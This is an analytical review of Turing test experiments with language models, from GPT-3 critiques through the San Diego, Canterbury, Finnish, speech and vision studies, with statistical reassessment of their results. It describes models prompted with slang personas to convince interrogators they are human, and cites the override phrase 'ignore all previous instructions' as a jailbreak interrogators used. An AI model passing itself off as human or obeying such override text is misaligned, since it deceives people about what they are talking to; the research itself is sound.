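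Chalmers was particularly struck by a set of letter puzzles. In one, the solver is told that abc changes to abd and must work out what iijjkk should change to. GPT-3 answered iijjll, which applies the same change to pairs of letters. Melanie Mitchell, who ran the test, had spent years writing Copycat, a program for these puzzles. Copycat was still better at them, but GPT-3 was not designed for them.

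Chalmers did not think that GPT-3 was close to passing the Turing test, and he wrote that human-level AGI was probably still decades away. He was inclined to credit GPT-3 with a weak form of intelligence, at least if behaviour is the measure of intelligence, which Block denies. He left open whether a system that never connects its words to perception and action could understand them. In a later *Q&A* with WashU, he said that a system that passes the Turing test was becoming a reality.

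### Later models and the Winograd Schema Challenge

Some of GPT-3's failures disappeared within two years. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes retesting GPT-3 on a question about a meaningless correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-3 had earlier invented a different explanation each time, but in the retest it always replied, "There is no known reason for this correlation."

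When a model suddenly does better on published questions, people may suspect that the company corrected its answers to those questions individually. But OpenAI also trained GPT-3 further to follow instructions, which could have improved its answers more generally. Testing the model on new questions of the same kind can distinguish the two explanations, because correcting the answer to one question would not help with the others.

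The improvement has been general. Leading chatbots in 2026 can handle problems involving wide tables, unsuitable clothes and five-digit sums, including versions that nobody has published. *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, an essay written after the release of ChatGPT, still said that language models struggled with simple mathematics and sometimes missed trivial inferences. The criticism about mathematics is no longer fair to the leading models, though they still make mistakes that a careful person would not.

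A test designed to replace conversation fared no better as an obstacle. In 2012, Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, which they based on the kind of sentence that Dennett had discussed. They wanted a test that a program could not get through by joking or changing the subject. Each problem comes in two versions that differ by a word or two:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.
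- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

The program has to identify what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second, which is obvious to anyone who knows how packing works. Guessing gets about half the answers right, and scoring requires no human judge.

The best program in a 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge contest scored only 58%. By 2019, language models with extra training on similar problems had passed 90%. GPT-3 scored between 88% and 90% in 2020 without such training. OpenAI found that many of the problems had appeared in its training data, though its score was only slightly lower on the rest. Davis and Marcus later co-wrote a history of the challenge in which they declared it defeated.

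GPT-3 did well on the Winograd Schema Challenge, but in the same year it suggested sawing a door in half to move a table. A model could choose correctly between two nouns without much of the common sense that people would use, although the challenge had seemed to require it. On WinoGrande, a larger collection whose designers had tried to remove statistical giveaways, GPT-3 scored about 78%, compared with 94% for people. An interrogator in a Turing test can probe further than either benchmark allows, by asking why the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase and what would happen if someone turned it sideways.

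### Objections that performance cannot answer

Marcus and Davis's examples were useful partly because later models could make them outdated. Their complaint that GPT-3 was unreliable can also be tested, but answering it takes a low error rate over many varied questions, not just a few impressive answers. The complaint that a short conversation samples too few abilities calls for direct tests of the others, so even a convincing performance in a five-minute Turing test does not answer it.

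No test score could answer Block's objection, because his machine replies perfectly by definition. Evidence about how a model works inside could bear on it. For instance, if researchers found that a model adds numbers by a general procedure, it would differ from a table of stored answers in the way Block thought important. But Block admitted that he couldn't say much about what kind of processing intelligence requires, so even a complete account of a model's workings might not settle whether it is intelligent.

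The same is true of the octopus argument if its defenders no longer predict that the model will fail. The dispute is then over whether understanding a word requires contact with the thing it names. A forecaster who defines AGI by what a system can do need not resolve that dispute, but one who also requires understanding would have to say what counts as evidence of it before a Turing test result could help estimate when AGI will arrive.

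## The San Diego experiments, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5

GPT-3's critics and defenders argued mostly from examples they had picked themselves. Measuring how often a model fools ordinary interrogators takes many games, some with human witnesses, and interrogators who don't know which witnesses are human. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran such games with successive models, and their experiments are the main evidence that a language model has passed a Turing test. They published their first results in October 2023, a few months after a company tried something similar on a far larger scale.

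### "Human or Not?"

The Israeli company AI21 Labs ran an online game in which people chatted with an anonymous partner for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. More than 1.5 million people played in the first month, according to *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023). Players had 20 seconds to write each message of up to 100 characters, so each side usually sent only four or five messages.

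The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4 and AI21's own Jurassic-2. A persona prompt gave each bot a name, an age, a job and a writing style. Some bots made spelling mistakes, many could refer to the local weather and news, and a few left the conversation if the other player was offensive.

Players correctly identified bots 60% of the time and people 73% of the time, for an overall score of 68%. The overall score is less impressive than it looks. The three figures imply that about 60% of partners were human, so a player who always answered "human" would have been right about 60% of the time.

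Players who asked for things that chatbots usually refuse, such as help with a crime, identified 65% of the bots they met. Those who remarked on spelling identified only 55%, probably because they took the bots' deliberate mistakes for human ones.

Players in AI21's game could pursue any aim they liked, so it is hard to say how well the bots would have done against serious interrogators. Many players amused themselves by pretending to be bots, and variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in messages written by people. Jones and Bergen also objected that players had to spend time defending their own humanity, and that the game had no weak program for comparison, so a high score could result from either good bots or inattentive players. In their own five-minute game, GPT-4 with one of AI21's prompts passed for human in 21% of 43 games, about half the rate in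 AI21's game. However, 43 games is a small sample, and AI21 had used many different prompts.

### Two-party tests of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o

In their first study, Jones and Bergen recruited volunteers through social media to play on a public website. In each game, an interrogator questioned one witness for up to five minutes, in messages of up to 300 characters. The machine witnesses were ELIZA and 45 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with different prompts and settings. The software gave more games to the versions that did better, so the weaker ones played very few.

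GPT-4's results depended heavily on the prompt. Interrogators judged it human in 49.7% of 855 games with the best prompt and in 6% of 18 games with the worst. The best prompt described a young, sassy person who typed carelessly, knew little and wasn't really trying to convince anybody. Telling a model to misspell more words generally helped.

Jones and Bergen considered the result ambiguous. A score of 49.7% is about what guessing would give, but interrogators judged real people human only 66% of the time. The human figure may also have been too low, because some volunteers who played witnesses pretended to be machines for fun. Interrogators who had met several machines in a row also began to expect them, so Jones and Bergen discarded 2,104 games.

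They ran a more controlled test the next year, described in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024). They published their hypotheses in advance and recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played once, in a randomly assigned role, which gave about 100 games for each kind of witness. The researchers reused the best prompt from 2023 with small changes. The published version of the paper (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) added a replication in which undergraduates questioned GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that was given the same prompt.

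| Two-party test | Machines judged human | Real people judged human |
|---|---|---|
| "Human or Not?" (2023) | Various models 40% | 73% |
| Volunteers (2023) | GPT-4 50%, ELIZA 22%, GPT-3.5 20% (best prompts) | 66% |
| Prolific workers (2024) | GPT-4 54%, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% | 67% |
| Undergraduates (2025) | GPT-4o 77% | 71% |

The title of the 2024 study claims more than its results support. Jones and Bergen counted GPT-4 as passing because its 54% score was not significantly different from 50% (95% interval, 44% to 63%), while ELIZA's was clearly lower. But a two-party test should compare how often interrogators judge machines and people to be human, and they judged people human significantly more often than GPT-4. With equal numbers of GPT-4 and human witnesses, they would have been right about 56% of the time, which is poor but better than guessing. In 2023 Jones and Bergen had described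 a more stringent standard, that interrogators judge the machine human as often as they judge people human. GPT-4 did not meet this standard in either study, but GPT-4o did.

Jones and Bergen attribute the human scores of about 70%, which may seem low, to the quality of the machines. Once some chatbots are good, interrogators can no longer assume that anyone who makes sense is a person, and suspicious ones will start rejecting real people.

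GPT-3.5's improvement from 20% to 50% is harder to explain. In 2023 it had scored only 14% in 28 games with the prompt that worked best for GPT-4, and Jones and Bergen expected GPT-4 to beat it again in 2024. The 2023 volunteers became more accurate with practice, but that isn't the reason, because GPT-3.5 did almost as badly in their first games. The participants, the prompt and perhaps the version of the model all changed between the two studies, which can't separate their effects.

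People who only read a conversation may be easier to fool than those who take part in it. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, gave transcripts of Turing tests to new human judges and to language models. GPT-4 was judged human more often than real people were, although it had been judged human less often than them in both live tests.

### A split screen and two witnesses

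Jones and Bergen then moved to the three-party test. Their paper appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at their university, who received course credit, and 158 Prolific workers. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness.

The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and wrote the first message in each. Neither witness could see the other's conversation. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to say which witness was human, how confident they were and why. Interrogators didn't learn between rounds whether they had been right.

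Jones and Bergen mainly tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two kinds of prompt. The simpler one told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included the rules, recent news and facts that the human players would know, such as the undergraduates' current course offerings. The persona prompt also told the model to play a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen chose the persona and the two models after trying five prompts and seven models in earlier games.

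ELIZA and GPT-4o, which was given only the simpler prompt, served as comparisons. A model's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human, so it would be about 50% if interrogators couldn't tell the difference. A model passed if ELIZA's win rate was significantly below 50% and its own was not. Jones and Bergen also tested the stronger claim that a model's win rate was significantly above 50%.

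| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 185 of 254 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 139 of 247 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | 47 of 123 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | 50 of 141 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 31 of 133 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | 27 of 125 |

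The table covers 1,023 games. (The counts for GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o without a persona give 35% and 22%, a point away from the published figures.)

GPT-4o's last place in the three-party test doesn't contradict its 77% in the two-party test, because it had a persona only in the two-party test. The two-party scores can also be used to roughly predict three-party results. In a standard model from psychology, how human each witness seems varies along a bell curve, and the interrogator picks the witness who seems more human. Under this model, the 2024 scores imply that ELIZA would win about 20% of three-party games and GPT-4 with its persona about 40%, and the undergraduates' scores imply about 55% for GPT-4o with its persona. ELIZA's actual 23% is close to the prediction, but nobody ran the other two match-ups.

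### How firm the 73% is

GPT-4.5 won 185 of 254 games, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 78% if the games were independent. They were not quite independent, because the same people played several rounds. The design had each interrogator meet GPT-4.5 with a persona only once, so one gullible interrogator could not account for several wins, but an unconvincing human witness could lose to it more than once. Even if this overlap halved the effective number of games, the interval would widen only to about 65% to 81%.

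A common objection to such experiments is that a machine passes if no difference is found between it and a person, which may only mean that the experiment was too small or the interrogators too careless. The objection is reasonable for some of the weaker results. GPT-4.5 without a persona won 42% of 76 games against Prolific workers, which was not significantly below 50%. The same percentage in 760 games would have been a clear failure. LLaMa with a persona won 45% of its games with undergraduates, but the interval runs from about 36% to 55%, so those interrogators may have been able to pick out the human nearly two times in three.

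The researchers could claim a pass from a null result if they decided beforehand how far below 50% a win rate could fall and still count as indistinguishable, and then ran enough games to rule out anything lower. This isn't necessary for GPT-4.5 with a persona, because its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups.

Carelessness is also an unlikely explanation. Interrogators who clicked at random would have picked every machine as the human 50% of the time, but ELIZA's rate was only 23%. ELIZA is easy to spot, so GPT-4o, which writes fluently, is a better check. Interrogators still identified it as the machine in nearly four games out of five when it had no persona.

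The participants were not experts, and they received credit or payment for taking part, with no reported reward for a correct verdict. Lay participants suit Turing's forecast, which was about an average interrogator. But the experiment can't show that an AI researcher with a large prize to win would do as badly. Jones and Bergen suggest testing experts, offering incentives and letting people practise with feedback.

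Their data give mixed hints about what such tests would find. In 2023, accuracy rose with the number of games people had played and was higher among those who knew something about language models. That knowledge made no difference in 2024 and had no consistent effect in the three-party games. GPT-4-Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, failed a different three-party test that had no time limit.

The undergraduates were better interrogators than the Prolific workers against all six machines. Jones and Bergen suspect the students benefited from common ground, since a student can ask another student about the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus. Even so, when GPT-4.5 had its persona, the students picked it as the human over their own classmates 69% of the time.

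### The persona prompt

The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 percentage points and LLaMa's by 18. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, even though it was still instructed to convince an interrogator that it was human.

So perhaps whoever wrote the prompt deserves the credit for passing. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions from somebody, and that people wrote ELIZA's rules too. A developer could also train the persona into the model, which would then behave the same way without the prompt. This is a good argument that the machine passed, since Turing allowed it all sorts of tricks.

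The pass is still limited evidence of the model's own ability, because people chose its persona after playing exploratory games to see which characters fooled interrogators. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, an announcement of the results, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". The 36% is therefore the more relevant figure for a forecaster who wants to know what a model can do on its own.

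A persona can also make the test easier by giving the machine an excuse for bad answers, as critics said of Eugene Goostman. The characters in San Diego had similar advantages. Under the 2024 prompt, the model's character was bad at mathematics, spoke no languages beyond those on its list and was not afraid to admit ignorance. The prompt also included instructions to keep most messages under 30 characters, which gave the interrogator little text in which to spot mistakes.

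The three-party test takes away part of this advantage, because the machine wins only if the interrogator finds a vague, sulky teenager more convincing than a real person. Jones and Bergen argue that a machine can't win half its games by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than half the people it is compared with.

That goes too far, because if interrogators believe that people write slang and machines write full sentences, a trick of style would beat a real person who writes full sentences. The Prolific workers were 39 years old on average, and many of them presumably did not type like an introverted 19-year-old. Interrogators cited style more often than any other class of reason for their verdicts. The results don't show how much of GPT-4.5's success came from style, but a test that also gave the persona to the human witnesses would help to find out.

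### What the interrogators asked

The participants in San Diego mostly made small talk, whereas Turing's specimen questions were about poetry, arithmetic and chess. In the five-minute three-party games, 61% of conversations included questions about things like the witness's day or job, and half touched on opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Interrogators asked outright whether the witness was human in 19% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

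The median conversation was eight messages long, so an interrogator typically decided after about four replies from each witness.

To see which strategies worked, Jones and Bergen compared how often interrogators were right in the games where they used each one. Two rare strategies went with the most accurate verdicts:

- Some interrogators typed something strange, such as random letters or made-up words. Kevin Lacker had exposed GPT-3 with nonsense questions in 2020, and the approach still seemed to work on much better models.
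- Others tried a jailbreak, a message meant to override the model's instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". A person will usually find this puzzling or funny, while a model may obey.

These are correlations, so the people who thought of such messages may have been better interrogators anyway. The same problem is clear in the 2024 test, where interrogators who accused the witness of being an AI were right 80% of the time, but many of them had probably made up their minds before the accusation.

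Interrogators were least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences. The result for human experiences counts against Mitchell Kapor's expectation that such questions would expose a machine. Jones and Bergen point out that people have written a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces, and that language models have been trained on it. In the 2024 two-party test, however, interrogators who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, well above average. Both the models and the format had changed since then. Kapor also had in mind more probing than a five-minute test allows.

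In 2024, verdicts were 78% accurate when interrogators asked about logic or mathematics. By the time of the later three-party games, the best use of such questions may have been to find out what a witness didn't know. Verdicts in those games were among the most accurate when interrogators judged a witness to be human because it did not know something that "any AI should know".

Interrogators usually explained their verdicts by citing how a witness wrote or how the conversation flowed. Many could report only a feeling about which witness was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test now measures humanlikeness more directly than intelligence.

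### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Four replies give little basis for judging anyone, so Jones and Bergen repeated the three-party test with a limit of 15 minutes. They recruited 205 Prolific workers and did not let them finish early. The median conversation grew to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead, with the same persona.

| Machine | Win rate after 15 minutes | Wins |
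|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with persona | 59% | 89 of 150 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 84 of 151 |
| ELIZA | 17% | 16 of 95 |

Both language models passed again. GPT-5's advantage over the human witnesses was only just significant after a correction for multiple tests, and a simple 95% interval for its win rate runs from about 51% to 67%.

The replication shows that the pass did not depend on a five-minute limit, but extra time may still help interrogators. LLaMa's overall win rate was 56% in both studies, but the earlier figure includes the undergraduates. Among Prolific workers alone, LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%. Chance could account for either drop, but they are similar in size and both are what one would expect if longer questioning helped. Interrogators in the five-minute study were also more accurate in longer games against LLaMa. Within the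 15-minute games, however, the number of messages made no difference to accuracy.

GPT-5's 59% is also well below the 76% that GPT-4.5 achieved with Prolific workers, but in this comparison both the model and the time limit differed. A newer model is not necessarily better at passing as human, since developers train chatbots to be useful assistants and the persona was chosen when GPT-4.5 was among the models being considered.

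If ten extra minutes lower a model's score by nine or ten points, a two-hour interview like those in the Kurzweil–Kapor wager could lower it much further, or the effect might level off once the interrogator runs out of ideas. Jones and Bergen name tests of an hour or more as a next step.

### More human than people

If GPT-4.5 had been indistinguishable from a person, interrogators would have judged it to be the human about 50% of the time. They did so 73% of the time, which is nearly as far above 50% as ELIZA's 23% is below it. Interrogators were therefore picking up some real difference between GPT-4.5 and the human witnesses, but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Someone who knew this could have identified the human almost three times in four by choosing whichever witness seemed less human.

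Jones and Bergen answer that people differ in this respect too. If both witnesses were human, one might regularly beat the other because of a livelier personality or a more casual writing style, and nobody would conclude that the winner was not human. On this view, GPT-4.5 with its persona resembles an unusually convincing person. This is a reasonable defence of the pass, and it agrees with Turing's own criterion, which is only whether the interrogator decides wrongly often enough. But it means that "indistinguishable" is the wrong word for GPT-4.5 and fits LLaMa's 56% better.

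The 73% arises because interrogators can't directly observe whether a witness is human. They compare each witness with their ideas of how people and AIs write. A machine can fit their idea of human writing better than a real person does, or differ more from their idea of AI writing.

ELIZA benefited from the second possibility. Some people picked it as the human because it was sarcastic, or because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. In the 2023 test, some interrogators thought it was "too bad" to be a current model. Its win rate therefore isn't purely a measure of gullibility, since these interrogators reasoned sensibly from what they knew about modern chatbots, even though they reached the wrong answer.

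People's ideas about how an AI writes can change quickly. If they come to expect lower-case slang from machines that are trying to pass, the persona that won in 2025 could become a giveaway, and the same model would score worse. The 15-minute games took place months after the first ones, so LLaMa's win rate could have fallen partly because interrogators had learned more about chatbots.

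## Experiments with other rules, judges and languages

One research group ran all the San Diego tests, and its successful models all used a persona prompt the researchers had chosen. Other groups have run live tests with different rules, in which machines won anywhere from one game in 37 to about half. Some researchers have also replaced typed conversation with speech or pictures, or put AI models in the interrogator's place.

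### The Canterbury experiment

Temtsin and colleagues at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand followed Turing's 1950 instructions more closely than anyone before them. They let interrogators ask questions for as long as they liked. They also ran the game in which a man poses as a woman, which Turing had proposed as the baseline for comparison with the computer game. After exclusions, 185 people took part in 37 games of each kind, and nobody played twice. The experimenters followed Turing's 1952 advice about jurors by keeping computer scientists and philosophers out of the computer game.

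The interrogator sat in a separate room with two laptops, one for each witness, and had to wait for a reply before sending that witness another message. The interrogator gave a verdict by sticking a note reading "COMPUTER" on one laptop and one reading "HUMAN" on the other. Everyone practised beforehand with a dummy chatbot.

Interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games (97%), but they were right in only 16 of 37 games (43%) between a man and a woman. (One sentence of the preprint swaps these figures, but the abstract and statistical tables match this version.) The men fooled interrogators in 57% of their games, while GPT-4-Turbo fooled them in 3%. GPT-4-Turbo therefore failed by Turing's standard, and it would also have failed with a pass mark of 50% or 30%.

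The man–woman game set almost the same standard as chance. The 95% confidence interval for the interrogators' accuracy ran from 28% to 59%, which includes 50%. Temtsin and colleagues still recommend measuring it, because it is closer to what Turing asked for. They have a point, since men may be more or less convincing in another group of people. But using 50% instead saves effort and probably doesn't change the result much. If the men's 57% were the pass mark in San Diego, GPT-4.5 would still pass with 73%, while GPT-5's 59% and LLaMa's 56% would be too close to the mark to tell whether they passed.

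Games with the computer lasted about 14 minutes on average, and games between a man and a woman lasted about 24. The experimenters advise allowing 44 minutes for each trial when repeating both games. They suggest that machines may have passed in other experiments because of the five-minute limit.

Their data give this suggestion little support. Only one interrogator misidentified the computer, so accuracy varied too little to show whether time affects it. Interrogators also decided when to stop, and someone who spots the machine quickly has no reason to continue. Only four games ended within five minutes, and the verdict was correct in all four. In San Diego, GPT-5 and LLaMa passed with a limit of 15 minutes, slightly longer than the average Canterbury game against the computer.

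The choice of model and prompt is a more obvious problem. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and the experimenters picked it over GPT-4 because it was cheaper. They instructed it to be a Canterbury student with a unisex name, to answer "in formal language for up to two sentences" and to ask few questions. They also asked for frequent grammatical errors, which is odd alongside formal language. The San Diego persona, by contrast, used slang.

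Temtsin and colleagues conclude that claims of a language model passing the Turing test are premature. This is too strong, because GPT-4-Turbo's failure with a formal prompt can't refute a pass by GPT-4.5 with a different one. They also think their result may generalise to other language models, but they support this only with their view that progress in language models has become incremental.

Even so, an old model and a poor prompt may not fully explain a win rate of 3%. In San Diego, GPT-4o without a persona won 22% of its five-minute games, while the upper end of the interval for GPT-4-Turbo at Canterbury is only about 14%. Something else about the Canterbury games, perhaps the interrogators or the quiet rooms, may have made the machine easier to identify.

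### Ten seven-minute games

In 2025, Restrepo Echavarría reported that ChatGPT-4 had also failed the Turing test, in ten three-party games of seven minutes each. The interrogators identified the machine correctly in nine games and said they had recognised it because it answered more intelligently than the human. The model could have been prompted to avoid this mistake.

If interrogators were guessing, the chance of exactly nine correct verdicts in ten would be 10 in 1,024, or 0.98%. Temtsin and colleagues wrongly describe this figure as the probability that ChatGPT-4 would pass the test. The result is good reason to think the interrogators weren't just guessing, but it shows little about how much better than chance they were. The 95% interval for the machine's win rate runs from almost zero to about 45%. A machine that fooled interrogators in 30% of games, as Turing forecast, would still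 win at most one of ten games about 15% of the time.

Temtsin and colleagues also complain that the report leaves out whether the interrogators questioned both witnesses at once and why the games lasted seven minutes. In *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, Giunti (2025) disputes the conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails and Restrepo Echavarría's claim that nobody had previously run even a minimally serious test. Giunti is right to dispute that claim, since Jones and Bergen had already published results from hundreds of games.

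### A test in Finnish

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to fail the Turing test in Finland. Models are trained on far less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. Finns are also heavy users of AI, and 83% of the people who registered for the experiment used language models at least monthly.

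In May 2026, 36 people played a three-party game online in Finnish against GPT-5.2. Each person acted as judge in one game while answering another judge's questions on the same screen. The judge typed a question, saw an answer from a person and one from the model side by side, and said which one was the person's, how sure they were and why. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict. Games had no time limit and took 30 to 100 minutes.

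The researchers described the experiment to the model and asked it for a suitable prompt. The model wrote the persona of a Finn aged 18 to 35 who chats casually, forgets details, sometimes dodges questions and avoids lists and balanced arguments. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer.

Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 (47%) were correct and 16 were wrong. The researchers counted the other three as undecided because the judges had chosen the lowest confidence level. The model passed because accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, the criterion the researchers had announced in advance.

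Finding no significant difference in so few games is weak evidence that there is none. If Finnish judges could identify GPT-5.2 in 60% of games, a 36-game experiment would fail to find a significant difference about three-quarters of the time. Among the 33 definite verdicts, the 95% interval for the machine's win rate runs from about 31% to 66%. Narrowing it to plus or minus five percentage points would require about 380 games.

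The judges also gave a verdict after every question, and were right 66 times, wrong 70 times and undecided 42 times. Averaging each judge's results and counting an undecided verdict as half right gives an accuracy of about 48%, with an interval from roughly 40% to 57%. Judges therefore did not do much better than chance on individual questions, though a final verdict draws on the whole conversation.

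The judges' reasons are more informative than the score. In 23 rounds, judges explicitly treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. One judge asked what the witnesses would tell their ten-year-old selves. One witness advised not worrying so much about other people's opinions, and the other advised exercising earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge took the first for the human because of a missing comma and a colloquial verb, but the human was the second.

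These judges noticed a real difference but interpreted it backwards, as many interrogators did with GPT-4.5. In earlier games of this kind between human groups, language was the most reliable clue because outsiders rarely mastered the local style. Judges who asked how language models work did slightly better than chance, as did those who looked for signs of a personal life, though the advantage for technical questions was not quite statistically significant.

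Benjamin Bergen had doubted whether models could work out on their own how to seem human. GPT-5.2 wrote a usable persona when asked, but it may have learned from descriptions of earlier successful prompts, which were public by then. The Finnish game also helped the machine by showing it the length of the human's answer, which the San Diego witnesses never saw.

Questions about a particular culture can still expose a model. In an earlier test among rock climbers, cited by Segersven and Henttonen, a model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This fits Mitchell Kapor's argument that a machine without human bodily and emotional experience would struggle to pass the Turing test.

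### Spoken conversation

In *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues tested nine systems that listen and reply in speech, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They recorded 28 people talking to the systems in a studio, usually for 20 to 60 seconds. Another 397 people listened to recordings in English or Chinese and decided whether the second speaker was human, making 2,968 verdicts in all.

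None of the systems came close to passing. Listeners took them for human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people in English and 70% in Chinese. The best system would have passed by the 30% rule that people applied to Eugene Goostman. The experimenters had even made the task harder for listeners by discarding recordings in which a system admitted to being an AI. They also discarded many recordings of people interrupting each other, because the systems could not interrupt.

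The systems' main problem was how they spoke. When people rated the recordings on 18 qualities, the systems came close to human speakers in remembering what had been said and in staying logical. They did badly on rhythm, stress and emotion, and they rarely hesitated or said "um". Their failure is therefore compatible with passes in typed conversation. The recordings date from 2025 and listeners could not ask their own questions, so the result may not apply to newer systems or live calls.

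### Pictures, single words and conversations

The largest set of experiments is in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), which Nature Human Behaviour scheduled for October 2026. It is the final version of *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* and covers 72,191 tests with answers from 636 people and 37 AI models. In the language tasks, people and models captioned pictures, did word association, or held a conversation. In the vision tasks, according to a Harvard summary, they identified the dominant colour of a scene, named three objects in it, or produced a sequence of places to look.

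A judge usually saw one answer and had to decide whether it came from a human or a machine. Judges were right about 57% of the time for captions, 53% for word associations and 57% for conversations. The result for word associations is not surprising, because a single word gives a judge little evidence. Fooling judges on tasks like these is much easier than passing Turing's game, and the large number of tests (72,191) does not change that.

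The tests were also passive, since judges read a finished conversation between two other parties. Zhang and colleagues doubled the length of the conversations from 24 messages to 48, but this helped only slightly. Telling judges that half of the answers came from humans made no significant difference.

An earlier version of *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* includes a live three-party game in which judges questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo, with a limit of 1, 5, 10 or 20 exchanges. The judges identified the machine every time. Judges who only read conversations, however, had found a ChatGPT model of the same generation harder to detect than most of the other models. The live judges could choose their topics and were trying to expose the machine, whereas the people in the recorded conversations had chatted about things like films and sport. The comparison supports the suspicion that GPT-3's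 good results with readers were weak evidence of how it would do under questioning.

Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a model imitated people and how well it scored on standard performance measures. Forecasters therefore can't assume that a model with better benchmark scores will be harder to tell from a person.

### AI models as judges

A judge may fail to tell a machine from a person because the machine's text contains no usable clue, or because the judge missed one. Giving the same text to a different judge can distinguish these explanations, because if a computer program succeeds where people fail, the text must contain a clue.

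*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested programs on 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute San Diego games. Each pair contained an interrogator's conversations with the human witness and with the machine, and the program had to say which was which.

| Judge | All pairs | Machine without a persona | Machine with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
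| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Human interrogators | 55% | 69% | 40% |

GPTZero, a commercial detector, beat all of these judges with 89% overall, and the persona made little difference to its score. It relies mainly on statistical patterns in word choice, which people can't easily notice and a persona apparently doesn't remove. It identified ELIZA only 59% of the time, because ELIZA does not write like a language model, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognised ELIZA every time.

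GPT-4.5 and LLaMa therefore wrote text that was distinguishable from human text, even when interrogators could not tell the difference or preferred the machine. Passing the Turing test evidently did not require an excess loss close to zero.

When the machine has a persona, reversing the human interrogators' verdicts would give an accuracy of 60%, slightly above Claude Opus 4.6's, and largely remove the chatbots' advantage over people as judges. People and chatbots may have used equally informative clues, but people more often drew the wrong conclusion from them. The AI judges may also have had an unfair advantage, because they were released after the models they were judging and could have seen similar text in training.

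In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations more directly. They asked people, GPT-4 and GPT-5 to explain short stories about lies, irony and misunderstandings. A judge then saw one human answer and one AI answer to the same story. A simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 93%. GPT-5 was harder to detect, but nearly all of its answers still contained enough clues to distinguish them from human ones.

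The 3,824 human judges used these clues badly. The researchers measured their performance with d′, which is zero for guessing and rises as judges get better. When people had to pick the human answer, d′ was 1.10 against GPT-4 and 0.27 against GPT-5, so they were right about 71–78% and 55–58% of the time, depending on the convention used to calculate d′. GPT-5 did much better as a judge, with a d′ of about 2.0, which corresponds to being right 84–92% of the time.

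The wording of the task affected the human judges too. When they had to pick the AI answer rather than the human one, their d′ against GPT-5 rose from 0.27 to 0.77, even though identifying one answer of a pair also identifies the other. Perhaps people have a clearer idea of how an AI sounds than of how a person sounds. The San Diego interrogators had to say which witness was human, which may have helped the machines a little. But they questioned witnesses live, and nobody has tried both wordings in that setting.

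AI models can be poor judges. GPT-4 was wrong more often than right when picking the human answer, because it favoured the longer one. Li and colleagues found that nine ordinary AI models could not reliably tell human speech from machine speech, so they had to train a model on people's ratings to do it.

### Why the results conflict

The live three-party tests are the most comparable of these experiments, since an interrogator put questions to one person and one machine in each.

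| Test | Model and prompt | Time limit | Machine's wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | GPT-4.5, slang persona | 5 minutes | 185 of 254 (73%) | 67–78% |
| San Diego | GPT-5, slang persona | 15 minutes | 89 of 150 (59%) | 51–67% |
| San Diego | GPT-4o, no persona | 5 minutes | 27 of 125 (22%) | 15–30% |
| Finland | GPT-5.2, persona it wrote itself | None | 16 of 33 definite verdicts (48%) | 31–66% |
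| Restrepo Echavarría | ChatGPT-4 | 7 minutes | 1 of 10 (10%) | 0–45% |
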